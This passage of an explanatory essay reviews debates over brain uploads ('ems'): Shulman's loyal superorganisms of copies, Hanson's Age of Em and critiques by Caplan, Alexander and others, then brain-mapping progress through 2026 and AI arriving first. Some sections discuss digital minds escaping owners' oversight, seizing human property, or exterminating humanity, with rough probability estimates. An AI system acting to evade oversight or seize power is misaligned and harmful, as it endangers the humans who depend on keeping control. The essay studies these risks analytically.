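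Resets would keep a group's aims from drifting, but they would not stop the group from changing its members deliberately. It could run the kind of experiment Hanson had imagined in 1994 on a million copies at a time, then use the best performers as templates for the next million. Most alterations would do harm. But a group that fell behind might be unable to pay for its hardware, so Shulman feared that competition would force groups to adopt profitable changes even at the risk of insanity or altered values. This could produce a population that earlier humans and uploads would have thought worthless.

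National laws would slow this only for a while, since countries that allowed superorganisms would outgrow the rest. Shulman added an example in which either of two powers could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own people to retaliation. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, but a superorganism would face only a temporary shortage of members. If it could double its hardware every month, it would return to its old size in less than four months.

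The example depends on the attacker knowing that a tenth of its members will survive. As the earlier gambles showed, lineages that last tend to avoid risks that every member shares. If the enemy might be able to kill every member, a cautious superorganism has as much reason for peace as anyone else.

Shulman thought that superorganisms would try to form a singleton to escape this competition, but that their values might become quite inhuman before they succeeded. He therefore suggested carefully choosing, testing and cultivating the first uploads, so that whatever grew from them would start out benevolent.

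### Hanson's reply

Hanson did not comment on the paper at first. *[link] Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, complained that he kept writing about uploads without mentioning it. A commenter there called the paper "an object lesson in taking ideas seriously", and another thought people would one day laugh at Hanson's uploads as they laugh at aeroplanes with flapping wings.

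Hanson answered in October 2011 in the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He pointed out that in both nature and business, loyalty is weaker in large units than in small ones. The parts of one brain share aims more than the members of a family do, and a firm is more united than a nation. He thought this showed that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. Parts of a large system have to adapt to different circumstances, and their values may change as they adapt.

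He used the same point against resets. A group that always returns to one saved state throws away what each copy learned in her job. It could keep a single mind that does every task fairly well, but specialists would do each task better. Shulman allowed new saved states after training, which weakens this objection because a group could keep one for each trade. But somebody has to check the loyalty of every additional version, and the versions will slowly grow apart.

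Hanson also doubted that anyone could make people much more loyal without a tradeoff. Genes and culture have been adapting humans to loyal teams for a very long time, so increasing loyalty further would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility.

Hanson argued that most of the gains are available through property, contracts and trade. Farmers have always faced starvation if they could not get enough from their land, and nobody needed to make them devoted to a superorganism. An upload can agree before copying that each copy will start with certain resources and will end when it can no longer pay. This would select somewhat for people who peacefully accept such terms, but much less than Shulman's argument required. Uploads need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft and enslavement by other families, so applying those rights within a family too would take little extra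 effort.

One of Hanson's readers noticed that the discussion of shared values had overlooked which values the copies share. A million copies who all believe that the individual comes first have the same values but will still refuse to die for one another. A superorganism needs copies who value the group above themselves, whatever else they disagree about.

Hanson's reply is convincing about scale, because Shulman gave good reasons to expect loyal teams of copies but fewer to expect that one team would take over an economy. Their views on short-lived copies were closer than they seemed. In his 2012 talk, Hanson described a plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself every morning. Each does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor has the rest of the day off and remembers a leisurely life, but he and his copies spend about 99 per cent of their combined hours each day working.

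Hanson suggested ways to make the ending of copies less harsh. Friends and lovers could belong to teams that are copied and ended together, so that nobody loses the others. Instead of ending, a team could retire to hardware that runs a thousand times slower and costs very little. A superorganism would not need such comforts, which make sense only if the copies still care what happens to them.

### Servitude, casual death and enjoyable work

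Bostrom returned to these questions in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a chapter about a world of many competing powers. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's summary and discussion from January 2015, covers the part on uploads and other digital workers. Much of this material repeats his 2004 paper, including its warnings about minds that outsource themselves and a rich civilisation with nobody conscious in it.

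Bostrom now paid more attention to what life would be like before that. Digital workers might live much as slaves do even if the law called them free, and employers might select workers who liked it. Employers would often find it convenient to copy a worker for one task and then switch the copy off, which in a sense kills a person. Bostrom gave several other reasons why very short lives might be the most efficient. In 2004 he had worried mainly about whether certain kinds of mind would survive, but here the copies can be fully human and the problem is how their employers treat them.

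He also reconsidered the drudgery he had imagined in 2004, and thought it unclear whether uploads who worked all the time would be unhappy. Competition would probably favour people who like work, and uploads would avoid some present causes of misery, such as injury. The answer depends largely on whether happiness makes people work harder.

Shulman's productive moments give some reason for hope, because a rested person absorbed in her task is often enjoying herself. But employers observe what workers produce and care less about how the work feels. A lawyer who drafts contracts all day because she dreads failing may be just as productive as one who loves the law, and competing employers would then copy both.

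Biological humans might do badly too. Bostrom imagined that most of them could become "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings". The summary's writer thought this unlikely, since people with some capital should do well unless somebody takes it from them or their population grows enormously.

### How devoted would the workers have to be?

In a discussion among the chapter's readers, one participant called it fanciful that employers would select people willing to donate everything they earned. He argued that in a competitive economy with low wages, an upload only has to be willing to create copies who will earn those wages, and that if a large fraction of people are willing, hardly any selection is necessary.

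Investors who insist on one rare trait have to settle for less of the others. Suppose a million people volunteer to be copied. If half of them accept low-paid copies, an investor can choose the ablest of 500,000. If the investor wants someone devoted enough to give away their wages, and only one in 100,000 is, there are ten to choose from. On a scale like an IQ test's, the best of ten would typically score about 123 and the best of 500,000 about 170, assuming that devotion and ability are unrelated. The most copied people could therefore have fairly ordinary values, because investors would be selecting mainly for talent.

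Another participant replied that it would be easy to find people who would ask for almost no assurances about what happens to their copies. An egoist who feels no connection with his copies might agree to anything. Once wages were low, uploads facing starvation would consent to extensive experiments on their minds in return for little more than a promise not to be left in abject pain. The participant asked why a willingness to donate should then seem so fanciful. The reply was that uploads earning near-subsistence wages would not have much to donate.

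The earlier figures partly support that answer. If Cleo gave up all she earned above her costs, the price of her contracts would fall from 0.15 to 0.10. Working only at her best and accepting deletion every hour would bring it down to 0.025. The objection is therefore strong against employers who want their workers' money, but weaker against Shulman, whose groups gain mostly from deletion. It would also work against Shulman if ordinary people would agree in advance to be Hanson's plumber. Nobody knows how many would, or whether the copies would still agree at the end of the second hour.

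The reply about starving uploads is more troubling for human values than the dispute over donations. In that reply, some people will let others alter their minds, so competition would no longer be limited to the motives of human volunteers.

One participant, presumably Hanson because another greeted him as Robin, also rejected the comparison with slavery. He wrote that most people in history were poor, but few lived like slaves. He added that uploads need not feel hunger, cold or sickness, and that their surroundings could look luxurious. Someone objected that uploads who cared about luxury would lose out to those who thought only about work. He replied that luxurious surroundings need not distract anyone.

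Others wondered whether the law could prevent poverty by treating each copy family as one person, with one vote and one guaranteed income. A family could make any number of copies but would have to support them itself. Critics asked what would happen to copies who had grown different from their family and wanted to leave, and who would protect prudent families from more efficient ones. Perhaps only an authority strong enough to be a singleton could provide that protection.

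The plan also would not keep most people out of poverty. If 99 families have ten members each and one family has 10,000, about 91 per cent of people belong to the large family, and each of them lives on a tiny share of its income. The other 99 families would be comfortable, as promised.

### Are uploads safe because they are human?

People who feared AI often preferred uploads. An upload starts with human feelings and a human upbringing, which a program written from scratch would lack. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, however, Salamon said that uploading is not a stable resting point, though it might help people build safe AI.

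LessWrong members disagreed about how much reassurance uploads' human origin offered. One member could not imagine any scenario with uploads that ended well, since the first upload would soon realise how much power it had. *3. Uploading*, a later essay in a series on AI and ethics, points out that uploads do not reliably share other people's aims, because humans don't either. A person who is harmless among eight billion equals may behave differently after being copied a million times and greatly sped up. Even if most people could be trusted with that power, the people copied most would not be a random sample.

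Uploads might also impoverish people without intending harm. A participant in one LessWrong discussion compared human workers with draft horses. After motor vehicles arrived, people moved more goods than ever, but a horse's work was no longer worth the cost of keeping it. He argued that earlier inventions had replaced workers in some jobs, but none had yet replaced them in all jobs at much lower cost.

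His opponent appealed to economic history. For two centuries, workers had feared that machines would leave them with nothing to do, but employers had used the machines to produce more. The population of the United States had grown enormously without driving wages down. Immigrants may lower pay in a trade if they all enter that one, but they make the whole economy larger when they enter every trade. Humans also differ from the horses because they grow their own food, while the horses had depended on humans for it.

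The defender of the comparison answered, as Hanson had, that copying removes the limit on population growth that kept wages up. He added that growing food takes land. If a field full of computers earns a thousand times as much as a field of wheat, the owner will raise the rent to match, and the farmer will have to leave. He imagined ghosts who would do any job for nothing. People without land would then have nothing left to sell, though landowners could live splendidly on the ghosts' work.

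The economic historian's side accepted that the argument for a Malthusian population of uploads was strong, and mostly disputed what would happen before it arrived. Evidence from the past two centuries is relevant to that earlier period, when hardware is still expensive and machines do only some jobs, but much less relevant to a time when factories can make workers faster than the economy can grow. Unlike the horses that cars replaced, people can own shares in the companies that replace them, though a worker who owns nothing when the first cheap uploads arrive would be in much the same position as the horses.

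## The Age of Em and its critics, 2016

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expanded his six-page essay into a book about nearly every part of an upload's life, including swearing, romance and the pipes that would cool upload cities. He called uploads "ems". He assumed that they are cheap to make, then applied standard findings from the physical and social sciences to work out what would follow. He again took competitive markets and light regulation as his baseline.

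### A thousand clans

Hanson expected most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. In the book's *Introduction*, he compares their members with Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. If a trillion uploads were running, an average clan would have about a billion members. Each clan would go by a single name, such as John, and the big clans would know one another so well that they would discriminate against rarer ones. A newcomer might then have to be much better than a John to get the same job, so motives that became common early would tend to stay common.

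These uploads love their jobs. They work hard for at least half of their waking hours, perhaps 12 hours a day as they experience it, or 72 hours in a six-day week. Hanson points out in *Caplan on Age of Em* that men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, though many of them would have preferred a shorter week.

At any moment most uploads would be *spurs*, Hanson's word for copies who do a task lasting a few hours and then end, or retire to hardware that runs them very slowly. Someone who works for 8 hours and rests for 16 uses three hours of hardware for each hour of work. As Hanson told io9, a copy who ends after her 8 hours uses only one hour of hardware per hour of work. That saves two-thirds of the hardware, or half if the working day is 12 hours, but the clan loses whatever she learned.

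Hanson wrote that most uploads would remember a lot of recent leisure. As with the plumber in his 2012 talk, this could be true even if hardly any uploads were at leisure at any given moment.

Employers would usually copy whole teams, whose members work, socialise and retire together. Competition would then favour some people for their effect on their teammates. A mediocre lawyer who keeps three brilliant colleagues from quarrelling might be copied a million times, and her taste in films would spread too.

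### What sets the wage

In a 2014 interview with io9, Hanson gave a rule for the wage in any job. In symbols it is

*w* = *h* + *T*/*n* + *e*,

where *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware, *T* is the cost of training an upload for the job, *n* is the number of copies who share that training, and *e* is whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete. (All the costs are for the same period, such as a year.)

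Of the wage's three parts, only *e* depends on what people want. Cleo would accept 5 a year after costs, and Ben wanted 30. If they are the only two candidates, *e* is 30, because Cleo's clan can demand nearly that much before Ben becomes a rival. If another capable lawyer would accept 6, *e* drops to 6. With costs of 10 and a training share of 0.1, the wage then falls from 40.1 to 16.1. Treating two willing candidates as enough is a bold simplification of Hanson's 1994 condition that there be too many willing uploads to conspire.

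Hanson expected that once people had scanned a thousand workers and found a thousand useful ways to adjust their minds, almost all wages would be within roughly a factor of four of the hardware cost. In a 2016 blog review titled *The Age of Em*, Bayesian Investor asked how far above subsistence the typical wage would be. A commenter, apparently Hanson himself, guessed 10 per cent.

The difference matters for how uploads would live. Suppose an upload who works 12 hours a day earns 10 per cent more than her hardware costs. She could cut her day to just under 11 hours and still cover that cost. If she earned four times the cost, 3 hours would be enough.

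The wage rule also makes pay much more equal, because anyone can copy a brilliant worker as cheaply as an ordinary one. In an Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes Hanson's example that if employers now hire fewer lawyers than janitors because lawyers cost more, they would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors once that gap closed. Most uploads would come from people whose talents are now rare and expensive.

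### Inferring character from today's workers

Hanson's earlier essay predicted who would be copied by asking who would agree to it. In the book he mostly asked which people are productive now and assumed that uploads would resemble them. Drawing on dozens of studies, he concluded that uploads would tend to be married, religious, clever, persistent, outgoing, conscientious, agreeable and calm, and to wake early.

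In *Book Review*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes a passage citing evidence that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and that rest restores it by 1 per cent a minute. At those rates, a lawyer loses 6 per cent after an hour's work and needs six minutes to recover. Hanson inferred that employers would divide many jobs into tasks of about an hour.

Hanson also drew on how people change with age. People today do their best work at around 40 to 50, so he expected most uploads to have at least 50 years of experience, and some to have a few centuries. Older people are also more trusting and composed, lie less, and commit fewer crimes, and he expected the same of uploads.

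To illustrate how far this sort of selection might go, suppose the clans descend from the most productive thousand of seven billion people, and productivity follows a bell curve. Those thousand are on average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between conscientiousness and productivity is 0.2, their average conscientiousness is about one standard deviation above the mean (0.2 × 5.3 ≈ 1.06), higher than that of about 85 per cent of people. Roughly one in seven of them would still be less conscientious than the average person. Choosing workers for productivity alone would therefore change the typical character noticeably without producing anybody very strange.

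The inference is weaker for traits that may result from success. For example, productive people may marry more because they earn more, in which case employers would gain nothing by choosing married people to copy.

Hanson also argued that uploads would be more religious because they would have low incomes. People in poor countries value religion, conformity and hard work more than people in rich ones do, and he thought subsistence farmers had similar values. He therefore expected uploads to be more like farmers. But he thought wealth changes values because rich people have less to fear from the threats that used to make them conform. An upload who never goes hungry or falls ill might not feel those threats either, however little she earns.

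Nobody has ever been a copy, so Hanson had no studies of how people feel about ending one and relied on a selection argument instead. He argued that people who think of the end of a spur, a copy made for a short task, as a question of "Do I want to remember this?" would make spurs, while people who think of it as dying would have to charge two or three times as much for their work. He added that traditional religions could continue but would have to clarify their teachings on the deaths and sins of copies.

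### What changed after 1994

| | The essay (1994) | The book (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| People copied most | Capable people who will work for low wages | The most productive people, often workaholics |
| Number of big clans | Perhaps a few dozen | About a thousand |
| The end of a copy | Like forgetting a party | Much the same, but now routine for most workers |
| Leisure | Only what pays for itself in the long run | Perhaps half a day, for copies that last |
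| Children | Few | Few, and often famous |
| Altering minds | Crude experiments, which he hoped would be unnecessary | Many small tweaks, but no redesign |
| Advice to readers | Diversify, don't delay uploading, live among uploads | Diversify, speed up research on modelling cells, mix human and upload institutions |

Hanson had derived attitudes to risk from evolution in a footnote to the essay, but they do not appear in the book's chapter summaries. He kept the general argument about selection but applied it mainly to a much longer period.

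Hanson called the present a "dreamtime", an unusually rich and fast-changing age in which people behave in ways that evolution will not sustain. His examples include low birth rates and the time people spend on art, politics and stories. Among foragers, art, politics and stories showed off ability and loyalty, and wealth now lets people indulge in them more without noticing whether they still work. Unless something like Bostrom's singleton controlled reproduction, he expected distant descendants to be poor and well adapted again. He thought uploads would be a step in that direction. Weaker limits on reproduction would favour whoever was best at getting round them.

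The uploads in the book are more like ordinary people than those in the essay. Hanson wrote that almost all of them would be near the range of human variation, and the typical one resembles a successful, happily married executive who goes to church. He thought the brain was too complicated for anyone to remove a large human capacity, though people might weaken the desire for art, sex or parenthood. Their society would be less familiar. According to Reason's reviewer, one of Hanson's larger conclusions was that it would be much more conformist and communal than ours.

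### Would the workers stay recognisably human?

Alexander liked the book and accepted most of what Hanson said would follow from cheap uploads. He was more sceptical about long-range forecasting. Hanson had praised predictions that an engineer, John Watkins, made in 1900 about life a century later, but Alexander judged only eight of the 28 even partly right. (Hanson's own claim was modest. He expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of cases where his main assumptions held, and at least 10 per cent overall.)

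Alexander worried most about the tweaks. Hanson had suggested that productive uploads might accept one that suppressed sexual desire. Alexander replied that a high enough dose of Paxil, an antidepressant, could already do that, and he expected employers to use such a tweak almost at once. He then imagined a stimulant that acted only on chosen parts of the brain, given to a worker who had no body to damage and a backup if her mind broke, and an employer with a switch to the reward centres of his workers' brains. People treated in both ways might never want to think about anything except their task.

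He placed them on a spectrum that ends in the "Ascended Economy", an idea he took from the philosopher Nick Land. In his example, a company that makes car batteries replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with software. Banks run by algorithms replace its shareholders. Its customers become similar companies, which use the batteries in lorries that carry raw materials to more factories. Each change is profitable, and in the end the economy grows very fast without benefiting anyone.

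Alexander expected uploads to end up "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman", in a passage Hanson quotes in *Alexander on Age of Em*. This outcome is close to Bostrom's society of minds that outsource themselves, but in Alexander's scenario it results from editing whole workers.

Hanson answered that Alexander underestimated how useful human habits are. Workers who take breaks produce more, even when they are well motivated. A wandering mind finds problems nobody asked it to look for. People who think only about the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who pay attention to friendships and office politics, and love can help people form and keep these relationships. All these habits arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expected employers to repurpose them more often than remove them. He added that Alexander, who had a demanding job and also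 wrote long essays, was the kind of person an upload economy would copy.

Hanson is probably right about a manager who has to notice trouble before it happens. He is less convincing about spurs, who make up the majority of uploads. As Shulman had pointed out, an employer can start every copy from the same rested state and end it before it tires. Alexander himself gave the example of a surgeon. The research on breaks would still apply to the surgeon whose state the employer saved, but her copies would hardly take any breaks.

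Alexander writes his essays when he isn't treating patients, and an employer who wanted a psychiatrist might have preferred him to see more patients.

A reader of Hanson's reply pointed out that the tweaks would be very profitable. If researchers made an upload who did the same work on 10 per cent less processing power, her copies could take over an industry, and the researchers might charge 5 per cent of its wages for the licence. Many people would therefore look for improvements, and small ones add up. Suppose each tweak reduces a worker's interest in anything but her job by 1 per cent. After ten tweaks she keeps 90 per cent of that interest, after a hundred 37 per cent, and after three hundred 5 per cent. Hanson believed that outside interests would make her better at the work, and if so, the process would stop earlier.

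Hanson defended his forecast only for the early upload era and offered no assurances about the long run. But that era would last a year or two of ordinary time and feel like several millennia to a typical upload, which gives researchers plenty of time to find three hundred tweaks.

The sociologist Steve Fuller took a more favourable view of competition in a review for the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*. In an extract that Hanson published in *Fuller on Age of Em*, Fuller credited him with showing that markets reveal a kind of intelligence people normally suppress because social norms discourage accurate self-representation. The idea fits Hanson's account of art, in which foragers disapproved of bragging, so people came to believe that they made music only for its own sake when they were also showing off. If uploads have easier ways to prove their talents, as Bostrom expected, employers might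 stop copying violinists, including those who took up the violin to impress people but came to love playing it.

### Docile slaves

Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, accepted that most uploads would be copies of a few people but asked why those people would be lively and ambitious. He suggested that employers would instead copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who would serve without complaint. On that view, most of Hanson's detail about upload society would be roughly the opposite of the truth.

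Hanson had suggested much the same himself in 2000 and 2008, but by 2016 he thought docility mattered much less than ability.

In July, Caplan (2016) gave his reasons for expecting most uploads to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". Most people would not see uploads as human, so the law would not protect them. Their first owners would choose which brains to copy, and would pick docile ones out of self-interest. Employers normally gain from treating workers well, partly because they don't know what each worker can do. They therefore can't set a demanding target without punishing people who are already trying their hardest. With uploads, they could find out by giving a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives and seeing what they achieved. They could then hold every other copy to that standard by threatening pain.

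Hanson read about slavery and replied in *The Future of Slavery*. *The Future of Slavery* distinguishes several ways of controlling a worker. An owner can direct everything by threats, as on a galley or a cotton plantation. He can give the worker some discretion and a share of the proceeds, as owners often did in skilled work. Or he can just collect a debt. Hanson thought that threats suit a few simple jobs, and that for complex jobs debt would work as well as slavery without harming motivation.

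Hanson found no data on how much slave buyers paid for docility. In personality research, docility correlates most strongly with neuroticism, which makes people less productive, and also with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs. This is weak evidence against Caplan, because somebody choosing from billions of people could look for the rare one who is docile, calm and brilliant.

Hanson's historical claims were also questionable. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, complained that some of Hanson's statements were wrong and others open to dispute. The first passage Hansen discussed put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. The 1860 census counted nearly four million slaves among about twelve million people in the slave states, or about a third. Slavery can therefore be much more common than Hanson supposed where it suits the main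 crop.

Caplan (2016) argued that most research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit, so it is weak evidence about people who cannot. This is a fair criticism of Hanson's evidence. Caplan's best example of terror in complex work was the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists feared execution if they failed. But one project is weak support for a general rule, and American scientists had built a bomb four years earlier without such threats.

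Human owners would also have trouble supervising uploads. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, noted that an owner who checked on his workers once a day would leave ordinary uploads alone for three or four years of their own time. He compared the uploads to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. An owner could appoint fast uploads as overseers, but he would then have to trust them.

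In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson added that the first scans would destroy the brain. The first uploads would therefore be volunteers who expected decent treatment, unless someone killed people to scan them. This protects people only at the start. Hanson conceded that attitudes to slavery might change, and if the law allowed it, copies of a single enslaved worker could fill a whole sector.

Caplan tried to measure how much depended on docility by checking some randomly chosen pages of the book, and concluded that about 80 per cent of it was wrong. Hanson recounted in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, setting aside four quotations that he thought Caplan had misread or not really judged. Of the remaining 19, Caplan had rejected 12. Six of those rejections rested on the belief that uploads would be like robots and would not quarrel or choose their own friends. Without that belief, Caplan would have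 disputed only about a third of the 19.

Hanson asked Caplan to name any docile, robot-like workers who were also outstandingly productive, and said that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots. This seems right about today's top performers, but it doesn't rule out using docile minds for simpler jobs or tweaking minds to make them docile. Caplan and Alexander both expected something like this.

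Caplan also called Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every month his "single craziest claim". He expected zoning laws, scarce resources and many other bottlenecks to prevent it, and put the chance at about one in a million even if uploads arrived. Hanson replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out farming and industry. Caplan's objection is less damaging to the forecast about motives. A slower economy would build hardware more slowly, so there would be fewer rounds of copying and selection each year, but employers would still choose among the same people.

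### The humans who own everything

Hanson described biological humans as marginal to the new world, though mostly comfortable. They could no longer earn wages, but together they had owned everything at the start, and their investments would grow with the economy. Caplan found the word "marginal" bizarre, arguing that nobody pities the majority shareholders of General Motors for not assembling cars. He guessed that about 2 per cent of the book concerned biological humans, and thought that an author who was truly neutral about whether uploads are people would have given them half of it.

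The owners' wealth could also affect the uploads' values, since rich humans might pay for uploads who play music or tell jokes. The owners' influence would depend on how well they could direct firms that change thousands of times faster than humans do. In a comment on Caplan's list, Hanson noted that shareholders have little control over public companies today. He also expected the human share of wealth to fall.

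Whether humans would keep their property is a separate question. Hanson called it a reasonable hope that uploads would leave them alone, as people now leave the retired alone, if both groups relied on the same laws and banks. Caplan answered that each human year would contain many generations of uploads. If each had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance over a hundred generations would be

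1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39 per cent.

This assumes that the risk stays constant. It might fall as respect for property became habitual, or rise as uploads forgot the people they came from. After a public debate with Hanson in October, Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson saw a 30 per cent chance of uploads exterminating humanity within a year. Hanson corrected this to at most 30 per cent. That upper limit corresponds to about 0.36 per cent a generation, close to the figure Caplan had made up.

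Caplan saw no such danger in the uploads he expected, because they would be too docile to rebel. He also thought they would not be conscious, so enslaving them would cause no more pain than shredding paper. His optimism depends on both beliefs. If he was right about docility but wrong about consciousness, humans would live in luxury off an enormous number of suffering slaves. Caplan (2016) expected people to treat uploads worse than animals and more like characters in a video game.

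### Disowning one's descendants

Hanson thought most uploads would have lives worth living. They would be free of hunger and illness, and poverty would carry little shame because nearly everyone they knew would be just as poor. They would also remember agreeing to the work and succeeding at it for years, and productive people tend to be happier. If such lives are good, trillions of them would add up to a great deal of good, as in his earlier argument with Hughes.

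Caplan asked why employers would provide the comfort if they could threaten to take it away. He also objected to Hanson's reminder that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few centuries ago, had lived near subsistence. Caplan argued that American parents who learned their child would be poor would hardly feel better to hear that most animals had been poor too. Hanson said he had offered the fact as something to consider, not as consolation.

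Alexander granted most of the argument from happiness. He thought it was hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people selected to enjoy working eighteen hours a day. But he pointed out that *Brave New World* also has plenty of food, little crime and full employment. He asked whether he might defend his own values even if he knew them to be provincial and arbitrary.

In the book's closing chapter, Hanson compared such critics to parents. He wrote that parents may disown children who oppose their values strongly enough, but should first try hard to see things from the children's point of view. He asked readers to do the same for uploads, and accepted that someone who did might still reject the uploads' world and be true to her own values.

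If Hanson is asking only that we look before judging, his request is hard to refuse. People have often condemned their children's habits and later found they had misunderstood them. Hanson also asked us to imagine how a farmer from a few centuries ago would see us, and most of us think at least some of the farmer's objections would be mistaken.

The comparison to a parent disowning a son is less helpful for deciding whether to create the upload world. That parent rejects someone who already exists and has a claim on her. The uploads don't exist yet, so a reader who dislikes their world is more like someone deciding whether to have a child or how to raise one. Parents consider what the child would value when making those decisions, without anyone accusing them of disowning him.

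Hanson also assumed that uploads would be our descendants. He expected copies of about a thousand people to fill most jobs, so for most readers the uploads would be somebody else's descendants. Caplan said that by his "descendants" he meant biological humans. A reader might accept that an upload is a person without feeling like its parent.

An upload's point of view is also less informative than a child's. A boy who tells his parents he likes his new life could have said he didn't, but the copies would be glad to exist partly because of selection, as in the dispute with Hughes.

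Hanson's own theory of moral change weakens the comparison further. He argued that people adopt new habits mainly because their circumstances change, and much less because they learn what is right. If so, neither the farmer nor the uploads would have special authority to judge our values. We would have reason to understand the uploads' values and to expect uploads to find them natural, but no reason yet to prefer them to our own.

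## Artificial intelligence ahead of uploads, 2016–2026

Hanson's 1994 argument applies if uploads arrive before human-level AI, which looks unlikely as of late 2026. Companies already sell AI programs that write software and draft contracts. Nobody has uploaded even a mouse, and researchers on brain emulation still mostly study worms, flies and small fish. People still disagree about whether any AI program is human-level, so the condition has not strictly failed.

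### The largest brain map

The largest brain map so far, by number of neurons, is of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced it on 3 September 2026. It covers the brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. To make such a map, researchers cut the tissue into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. AI programs then trace every neuron from one picture to the next. The AI tracing made the project possible, but it was not reliable enough to use without checking, which took human experts years. The result is a *connectome*, a wiring diagram of which neurons connect to which.

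A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the current record map, which is of a fly. The record in 2020 was a map of half of a female fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons. If maps kept doubling in size about every 2.2 years, as they have since then, they would reach human size in about 42 years, in the late 2060s. Two maps of flies are a poor basis for a forecast, though, and better AI could make that date much earlier.

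Artificial intelligence has already made brain mapping much cheaper. The newest tracing programs have cut the most important error rates by at least 90%, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.). The cost of each finished neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first map of a worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

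The largest piece of human brain scanned in this much detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people had fully checked 104 of them.

### From a map to a working brain

After the fly map came out, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games and trading cryptocurrency. On 14 September, the neuroscientist Mineault replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". In Beat Saber, the player slashes at blocks in time to music. The virtual fly's maker trained it on a single track, and it fails on others and makes little use of visual input.

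A connectome records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how each neuron responds electrically. Mineault describes a 2024 model in which Philip Shiu and colleagues worked around the missing data crudely, by giving every neuron the same settings and multiplying all the connection counts by one number found by trial and error. The model still produced simple behaviours.

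This works partly because flies are wired much alike and their wiring strongly influences their behavior. Learning matters more in the mammalian cortex, which is a problem for uploading because an upload has to preserve what makes one person different from another. If Alice dislikes holidays because of something that happened when she was nine, the cause may lie in the strengths of the connections between her neurons, which the map doesn't show.

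In March 2026 a company called Eon Systems said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse within two years and eventually a human. Eon released its brain model, which is based on Shiu's, but had not released the new part, the link to the body.

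Whether Shiu's model counts as an emulation depends on the definition. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, call a model an emulation only if it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons, and a simulation if it only produces the same outputs. Their minimum for an emulation includes connections that grow and disappear with experience, interacting systems of chemical signals, and neurons with several compartments. Shiu's model, whose neurons have a single compartment and identical settings, falls well short of that.

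The main obstacle to uploads is a lack of data rather than computing power. A simplified model of a mouse's brain needs one or two terabytes of memory, which would fill four to seven of the largest graphics chips available in 2025. Researchers have run simulations close to human scale, though these were more tests of the computers than reproductions of anyone's brain. But nobody has recorded 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. In humans, doctors can record only from tiny regions during medical treatment. Mapping destroys the brain, so any recordings have to come first, and for a human they would cover almost none of it. Researchers would therefore have to infer how each neuron behaves from its structure, which no one knows how to do yet.

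The models also largely leave out chemical signals that alter the activity of many neurons at once. Hanson had expected early uploads to fail on this sort of detail, and it is a serious omission for a theory about motives. In his comparison with porting software, researchers have so far copied a small part of the program and understand some of the language it is written in.

### What Hanson said would follow if AI came first

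Hanson considered this possibility in 1994 but said little about it. In one footnote, he advised readers to prepare for early AI exactly as they would for uploads, by saving and by owning more than their ability to work. In another, he applied his warning about treating uploads as property to AIs "capable of wanting to revolt".

He also wrote that the upload era would end when human-level AI became available "at competitive hardware costs". The outcome therefore depends on price as well as the order of arrival. If an AI lawyer needs hardware costing 1,000 a year while Cleo's copies charge 15, clients would keep hiring the copies even though the AI came first. If the AI costs 10, scanning Cleo isn't worthwhile.

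AI could also speed up uploading, as it has already sped up brain mapping. But by the time the first uploads exist, programs might have taken the jobs that were supposed to pay for them. People might still upload to live longer, or because a rich relative paid. They would be a small population with savings, and nobody would have a commercial reason to make a million copies of any of them.

### Which parts need human minds

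Some steps of the 1994 argument depend on the workers having once been human, while others need only cheap copying, competition, and differences that carry over from one version of a worker to the next.

| Step in the argument | With uploads | With AI programs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies start with the original's motives | The motives are a human being's | Copies match, but training produced the original |
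| Somebody agrees to copies at low pay | The upload decides | The owner decides |
| Sorting changes who is common | It chooses among existing people | Developers can also make new kinds |
| Copying lowers wages | Yes | Yes |
| Traits that lead to more copies spread | Yes | Yes, if later versions keep them |

The step about wages is simpler for programs than for uploads. Cleo's copies charged 15 because their hardware cost 10 and she insisted on another 5. A program with the same hardware costs can be hired out for 10 because it has no minimum of its own. Its owner will charge more if there are no rivals, so low prices now depend on competition between sellers, much as Hanson's argument depended on there being too many willing uploads to conspire. Either way, the owner keeps any surplus.

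In 1994 Hanson predicted that a population of uploads would value life even when it is hard, because people who felt otherwise would refuse to be copied. Consent plays almost no role in copying AI programs, since nobody asks a program whether it wants another copy. A firm might train it to say yes, but the answer would not decide how many copies the firm runs.

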